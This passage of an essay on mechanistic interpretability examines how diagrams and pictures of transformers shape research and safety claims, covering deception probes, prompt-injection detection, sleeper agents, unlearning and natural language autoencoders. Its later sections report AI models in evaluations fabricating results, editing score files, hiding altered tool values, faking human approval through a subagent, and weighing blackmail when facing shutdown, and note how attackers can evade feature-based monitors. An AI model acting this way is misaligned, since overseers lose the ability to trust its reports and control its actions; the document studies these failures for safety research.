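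The choice of method also greatly affected which parts of the model were included in a circuit. When the two methods extracted a circuit of heads and MLPs for the same task, the parts found by both made up 23% of the parts found by either, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A diagram of such a circuit may therefore reflect the method that produced it more than the task it is meant to explain.

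Li and Subramani suggest that models may reuse general machinery across tasks, which could help them handle new ones, so shared parts aren't necessarily a fault. Of the 17 parts common to all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B, 14 were whole MLPs and one was a head that acts as an attention sink. Addition was an exception, because removing only the heads and MLPs unique to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks. These results count against assuming that every circuit is a procedure the model uses for only one task, but they don't rule out such procedures.

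#### A test that needs a picture

Some tests require an assumption about how models store information. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm for a task and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. For the "Mary" task, one variable might be the repeated name. The researcher copies the part of the activations that the map assigns to this variable from the network's run on one sentence into its run on another, then checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

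Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. With flexible enough maps, even language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the "Mary" task with 100% accuracy. Researchers would have credited the model with a match that the map's flexibility produced.

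Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, because they think models store concepts as directions. A high score is then meaningful only if they are right. This is the clearest written evidence that a picture shaped research, but the picture is the newer one, in which each concept has a direction. It did not necessarily lead to an error, since many concepts may well be stored linearly.

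#### Incentives

There is little evidence that pressure to publish also led to weak testing, though it might have. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, gave millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. NLP researchers had reasons to adopt that label, since students needed supervisors and researchers needed funding. This does not show that grants or publications rewarded weak experiments. Peer review did not solve the problem either, since Lin and Liu's sample included papers from leading peer-reviewed conferences.

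### How much the pictures still explain

The mistakes linked to the pipeline picture are the easiest to explain without it. The idea of stages came from older research, and the probes were a weak test of it. The best direct evidence that a diagram misled anyone is McCormick's account of misreading the side arrow in the standard drawing, but McCormick doesn't connect the misreading to a mistaken research result.

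For attention, the pictures probably mattered more. Neither inheritance from brain science nor the split between communities explains why people read attention maps as explanations. Weak testing explains how that reading survived until 2019, but not why people found it convincing. The name "attention" and the plots are a likely reason, since both make a weight look like the model's judgement of what matters. But this evidence is circumstantial. The plots came first and the mistaken readings resembled them, but that doesn't show how anyone arrived at those readings.

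The evidence on the neuron picture is mixed. The idea came from older research, and some neurons did detect snow or curves, which would have encouraged researchers to believe it whatever they had learned as students. But the picture's simplicity may explain why it spread further than the objections to it. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues saw people assuming that each neuron stands for one concept. This is useful expert testimony, though they didn't measure how common the assumption was or what it led to.

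An experiment could give better evidence. Researchers could teach one group of newcomers the lookup drawing and another the weighted average, then ask both groups what the same attention map proves. They could also ask newcomers what the examples that most strongly activate a neuron prove, before and after a lesson on distributed representation.

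## Which safety claims still rest on the pictures

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the tests it ran beforehand. Some now include evidence from inside the model. In one, Anthropic lists sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other, among its practical tools. Misreading this kind of evidence once led to a mistaken research paper, and it could now contribute to a decision to release a dangerous model.

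Companies have good reasons to look inside their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a test in which the model had to complete a harmful side task on a real Linux machine without making a second model suspicious. The second model could read everything the first one wrote, including its reasoning. With the most effective prompts and extended thinking switched off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22% of attempts. Developers who only read what a model writes could therefore miss a lot, and its activations might reveal some of it. But several conclusions that people draw from activations still depend on the teaching pictures.

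### Attention to an instruction

The lookup picture makes it natural to think that if a model attended to an instruction, it took the instruction into account. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2025) rely on a more careful version of this idea in *Attention Tracker*, a method for detecting prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in text that the model will read, such as a web page. The researchers report that during an attack, certain heads "shift focus from the original instruction to the injected instruction". They measure this with a score:

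focus = (1/|H|) Σ_h Σ_j α_h,j

H is the set of chosen heads, j runs over the tokens of the original instruction, and α_h,j is head h's attention weight from the last position to token j. A low score triggers an alarm.

The best defence of this method is that a score that reliably falls during attacks is a useful warning, even if it doesn't explain what the heads are doing. Hung and colleagues also choose their heads by comparing normal prompts with attacked ones, so heads that mostly attend to a sink don't dominate the score. On their test data, the method outperformed earlier detectors.

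A model can have a high score without obeying the instruction, or even using it. A head can attend to an instruction and copy only its language or position. A model can also use an instruction to work around it. In the earlier experiment on forbidden words, the average attention to "Do not" was the same whether or not the model obeyed.

The simplest causal test is to delete or reverse the instruction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. To show that particular heads carry the information, researchers have to intervene on those heads, as Gurnee and colleagues did in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They selected 1% of the heads in the workspace layers by what the heads copy, not by where they attend. Then they added a concept to the model's activations and checked whether the model could report it. When they set the selected heads' outputs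 to zero, the rate of correct reports fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Zeroing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower it.

The intervention changed the model's top next-word prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so it hadn't simply broken the model. This is good evidence that those heads help carry concepts the model can report. A claim that a model took a safety instruction into account needs a similar experiment on that instruction.

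### No sign of deception

One safety claim is that no deception feature was active, so the model was not deceiving anyone. This relies on the picture of a neuron as a concept detector, but with a direction in place of the neuron. It assumes that deception has its own feature, that researchers have found it, and that it is active whenever the model deceives.

Published statements are worded more carefully than this claim, but readers can easily mistake them for it. Anthropic writes that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of" several kinds of misconduct, including long-horizon strategic deception and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. That sentence describes the model's behaviour, while the card's separate analysis of activations found signs that the model represented some of its own actions as fabrication or rule-breaking. Anthropic concluded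 that these findings resembled those from earlier models and were not "indicators of significant misalignment concerns".

The best argument for looking for a deception feature is that detectors of this kind often work. Researchers train models called "sleeper agents" to behave well until a trigger appears, and standard behavioural tests can miss them. Barez and colleagues point out that MacDiarmid and colleagues still detected them from their activations in 2024. But researchers had deliberately trained these models to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive in some other way might represent deception differently.

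#### How well deception probes work

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety test.

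The best probe had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would get 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

The probes performed impressively on data unlike their training data, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered them insufficient as a robust defence. The 1% standard is also easy to meet, because ordinary chat seldom involves deception. A probe that detects the topic of deception might flag many more honest answers in a conversation about fraud.

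*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors on a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, and they differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. The three detection methods it tested, some of which use activations, consistently missed certain kinds of lie. They did especially badly when nobody could tell from the transcript alone that the model had lied, which is when a detector that looks inside the model would be most useful.

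Getting probes to generalise to data unlike their training data ("out of distribution", or OOD) was still a research problem in September 2026, when *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* treated it as a question of choosing the right part of the activation space.

#### The arithmetic of a clean result

Even a fairly good detector provides less reassurance than people might expect. Consider a hypothetical developer with 1,000 cases to check, who believes that 10% of them involve deception. The detector catches 60% of the deceptive cases and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

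| Result | Deceptive | Honest | Share that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Clean | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A flag raises the probability of deception from 10% to 57%. A clean result lowers it to 40/895, or about 4.5%, which is still far from zero. A flag multiplies the odds of deception by 0.60/0.05 = 12, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42.

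A clean result is weaker evidence than a flag because the detector misses many deceptive cases but flags few honest ones. A clean result would be strong evidence if the detector missed almost nothing, but developers can rarely be sure how often a detector misses. They can measure false alarms on any amount of ordinary honest text. To measure misses, they need known examples of the deception they are worried about, and most of the examples they have come from models that someone instructed or trained to deceive.

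Suppose the detector catches 95% of these staged cases but only 20% of the deception that occurs in real use. After a clean result, the developer will think the probability of deception has fallen from 10% to 0.6%, when it has fallen only to 8.6%.

Running the detector again may not help either, because if it always gives the same result for the same case, the probability stays at 4.5%. Five clean results would lower the probability to about 0.15% if the detector's errors occurred at the original rates and were independent from one run to the next.

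#### The parts nobody checked

Detectors also cover only part of a model. Barez and colleagues suggest that the "most insidious" risk of mechanistic interpretability may be false confidence. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. In another example, a team checks the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds none that cause deception. A feature with a harmless description could still cause it.

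They also list some specific inferences that fail:

- An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without computing them the way the model does.
- A circuit that is sufficient for the test examples can leave out backup pathways and unusual cases.
- A feature can have a clear meaning without the model using it.

The SAE only approximates the model, so failing to find a mechanism in the SAE doesn't show that the model lacks it. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A team could therefore check every feature in the smaller SAE and still miss the relevant one.

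Two experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show how this could happen. One used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward models (the systems that score its answers during training) and to hide this aim from users. The Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation tends to make the model output, listed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The logit lens listed neither word at the same positions. Someone who used only the logit lens would have reported no sign of the hidden objective.

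The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens on ordinary coding prompts, but the lens showed no signal on non-coding prompts. That absence may be correct, since the misbehaviour was specific to coding. But a developer who tested only general conversation would have learned nothing about how the model behaves when writing code.

Causal tests can do little to support a claim that a model lacks a feature, because researchers can't intervene on a feature they haven't found. They can estimate how often their methods miss things by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking another team to find it, as in the reward-model example. Barez and colleagues recommend that teams state how much of the model they examined. For example, a team could say that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution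 scores, and leave open whether one exists elsewhere.

### A dangerous fact located and removed

When developers claim to have located a dangerous fact and removed it, they assume that a model is a pipeline with storage, where each fact has an address. The same assumption appears even in the survey by Barez and colleagues, in a simplified example of how to use the editing method ROME. In the example, a model reveals an administrator's password whenever a secret trigger comes before the question. Researchers use Causal Tracing to identify an MLP as "the place that stores this faulty association". They then edit it so that the model ends its reply without giving the password.

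Hase and colleagues found that edits work at nearly every layer, which is evidence against the middle step. The edit in the password example may well succeed, but that wouldn't show that the password had been stored where the edit was made or that the model no longer contains it.

The survey's example of removing knowledge about bombs has a similar gap. The method, PISCES, uses an SAE to find features related to the topic and then changes the output vectors of an MLP. In the example, one relevant feature stands for chemicals used in explosives and another for equipment used to make atomic bombs. The MLP has only two output vectors, and only the second activates either feature. It activates the equipment feature, so PISCES rebuilds it with that feature's sign reversed. According to the example, any output of the edited MLP "no longer contains features associated with bomb making".

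That conclusion applies only to one MLP and the features its SAE can detect. Neither output vector activated the chemicals feature even before the edit. If the model has information about those chemicals, it probably enters the stream somewhere else, and the edit doesn't remove it. Barez and colleagues warn that methods like PISCES may leave some knowledge accessible through certain prompts, without any sign that the removal failed. They also warn that a backup pathway could take over after a team believes it has removed a circuit for deception.

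These edits can still be useful. A model that refuses most prompts for a dangerous fact is safer than one that gives it freely, and the survey reports that newer editing methods damage a model's other abilities much less than ROME did. A developer can justifiably claim that the fact has become harder to get.

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested the stronger claim in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts, from which the others could not be inferred. If the information had been gone, the models should have kept failing on the others. Instead, they recovered 88% of their original accuracy. These methods train a model to forget, unlike edits such as ROME, but developers could apply the same test to an edited model.

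A developer who wants to claim that a fact has been removed from a model should try to recover it with paraphrases, other languages, deliberate attacks and further training. If all of these fail, the developer can say that none of them recovered the fact. This is much stronger evidence of removal than a changed answer to the original question, although a better attack might still recover the fact.

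### Reading the middle layers

The pipeline and workspace pictures both suggest that a model's thoughts are in its middle layers, in readable form. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes an activation at one token and describes it in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* says that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the method "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection". NLA descriptions are much easier to read than a list of words or features, so it is easy to forget that a language model wrote them and may have added details of its own.

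Anthropic used NLAs in its assessment of Mythos 5.1. A Claude-based investigator went through transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for places where the model's activations differed from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one transcript, the model rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and said "in my runs" the second version won decisively, although it had no tools for running code. At those words, the NLA descriptions included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". The transcript already shows that the result was invented. The descriptions add evidence that the model represented it as invented, which matters for distinguishing a lie from a mistake.

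The evidence is weaker in another example. The model had spent many simulated months giving emotional support to a dependent user, and it handled the conversation well. The NLA described the conversation as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", although nobody had mentioned a test. The model may have internally represented the conversation as a possible test, or the NLA may have picked up that the text resembled one. Much later, the model's written reasoning briefly included the possibility that the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test. This fits the first explanation but doesn't show that the earlier descriptions were right.

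The investigator worked only on flagged transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, and the card includes no false-alarm rate for the descriptions. The descriptions are most convincing when people can check them against something else. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, Anthropic used NLAs to find the training data responsible.

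#### The Jacobian lens in alignment evaluations

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on six cases from Anthropic's evaluations of its production models:

| Situation | Some words in the lens | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant facing shutdown finds material for blackmail | leverage, threat, fictional | Declined to use it |
| A search returns invented news about Anthropic | fake, injection, fraud | Left the results out and reported invented progress instead |
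| A search for a bug in a codebase finds nothing | panic, fake | Decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery |
| A system needs a better performance score | manipulation, realistic | Edited the score file |
| A tool returns a wrong value | hiding, secret | Replaced the value without saying so |
| An action needs approval | fake, fraud, unsafe | Had a subagent approve it and used this as human approval |

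In several of these cases, the words appeared before the model had written anything that suggested deception, but they don't establish that it planned to deceive. Someone reading a story about an affair and a threatened assistant might think of leverage without planning to blackmail anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed nobody in 180 normal runs of this scenario, so a monitor that treated "leverage" as a sign of blackmail would have raised a false alarm.

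Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of the words about evaluation by removing the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and related words from the workspace layers. They ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or 7%. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising a test.

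Nanda is less sure what this shows. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that the intervention may simply have stopped the model from saying words like "test". Whether the model writes such a word in its reasoning strongly affects what it does next, so blocking the words only in its output might have much the same effect. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test. An experiment that blocked the same words only in the output would help separate the two explanations.

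Nanda predicts that the lens will be moderately useful in audits, mainly for generating hypotheses. The search results are a good example, since Nanda would not have thought of prompt injection without the lens. But Nanda also expects the lens to miss important things, produce many false positives, and be no help in some investigations. Hardly any existing interpretability method does better by these standards. Gurnee and colleagues say that a model might carry out sufficiently practised misbehaviour without using the workspace, and they don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through it.

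Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent and compared it with other tools. Nanda finds the results encouraging but doubts whether the NLAs that helped establish the correct answers are reliable enough for that purpose. Agreement between the lens and the NLAs is better evidence than one reading alone, but both methods depend on how a model's activations relate to words, so they could make similar mistakes.

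Causal tests support some claims about what a model is thinking. The swap of "spider" for "ant", for example, is good evidence that the model was using that concept. But the choice of comparison matters. In an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, cited by Lin and Liu, activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace had the same effect as patching the supposed direction, so the behaviour alone couldn't show which one the model normally used.

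An auditor can use a reading without an intervention to decide where to look. With a good intervention, the auditor can conclude that a particular representation influenced a particular answer, but neither method gives a complete account of the model's reasoning.

### From test prompts to deployment

Diagrams of transformers give each component a label and a place, so readers can easily assume that the label applies to every input. After experiments on two models with planted misbehaviour, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens "can serve as a screening tool for trained-in misalignment". But to screen a new model, the lens would have to work on misbehaviour that nobody planted and on prompts that nobody chose with that misbehaviour in mind.

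Expecting components to behave consistently has some merit. A released model has the same weights on every input, so a head that copies names in tests is still the same head after release. The experiments also used ordinary prompts that gave no hint of the planted misbehaviour. In the model that cheated on coding tasks, the warning words were already present before reinforcement learning and remained, more weakly, after safety training.

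A model's computation depends on its input as well as its weights, and people will give a released model inputs that the researchers never tried. Training a model to have a hidden objective can also make the objective unusually easy to find. Nanda says such training may leave a model constantly representing the narrow subject it was trained on, and is unsure how well the results will carry over to real models.

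Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors, directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, often work less well on tasks that differ only somewhat from the original ones. A vector that reduces toxic language on a standard test may not work on new slang or in other languages. SAE features may respond unreliably to unfamiliar text, and circuits may be incomplete, like the earlier ones for "him" and "her", which failed on a new kind of sentence.

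An explanation can also be incomplete even when the inputs stay the same. The survey gives the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of how these networks work. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues found both incomplete. These networks are far simpler than a language model, and the researchers had studied them closely.

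Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs on which a safeguard fails. If they know which features a monitor uses, they can search for prompts that leave those features inactive. A safeguard therefore has to pass tests by people who know how it works and are trying to defeat it. If researchers intervened on a component across many kinds of input, the results would support a claim about how it behaves on those kinds, and a developer could then monitor for other kinds of input.

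Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added to the card's alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This applies to tests of behaviour as much as to tests of components. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep checking interpretability tools on live data and combine them with behavioural safeguards, partly because these tools can fail silently. For example, a steering vector can stop working without producing an error message.
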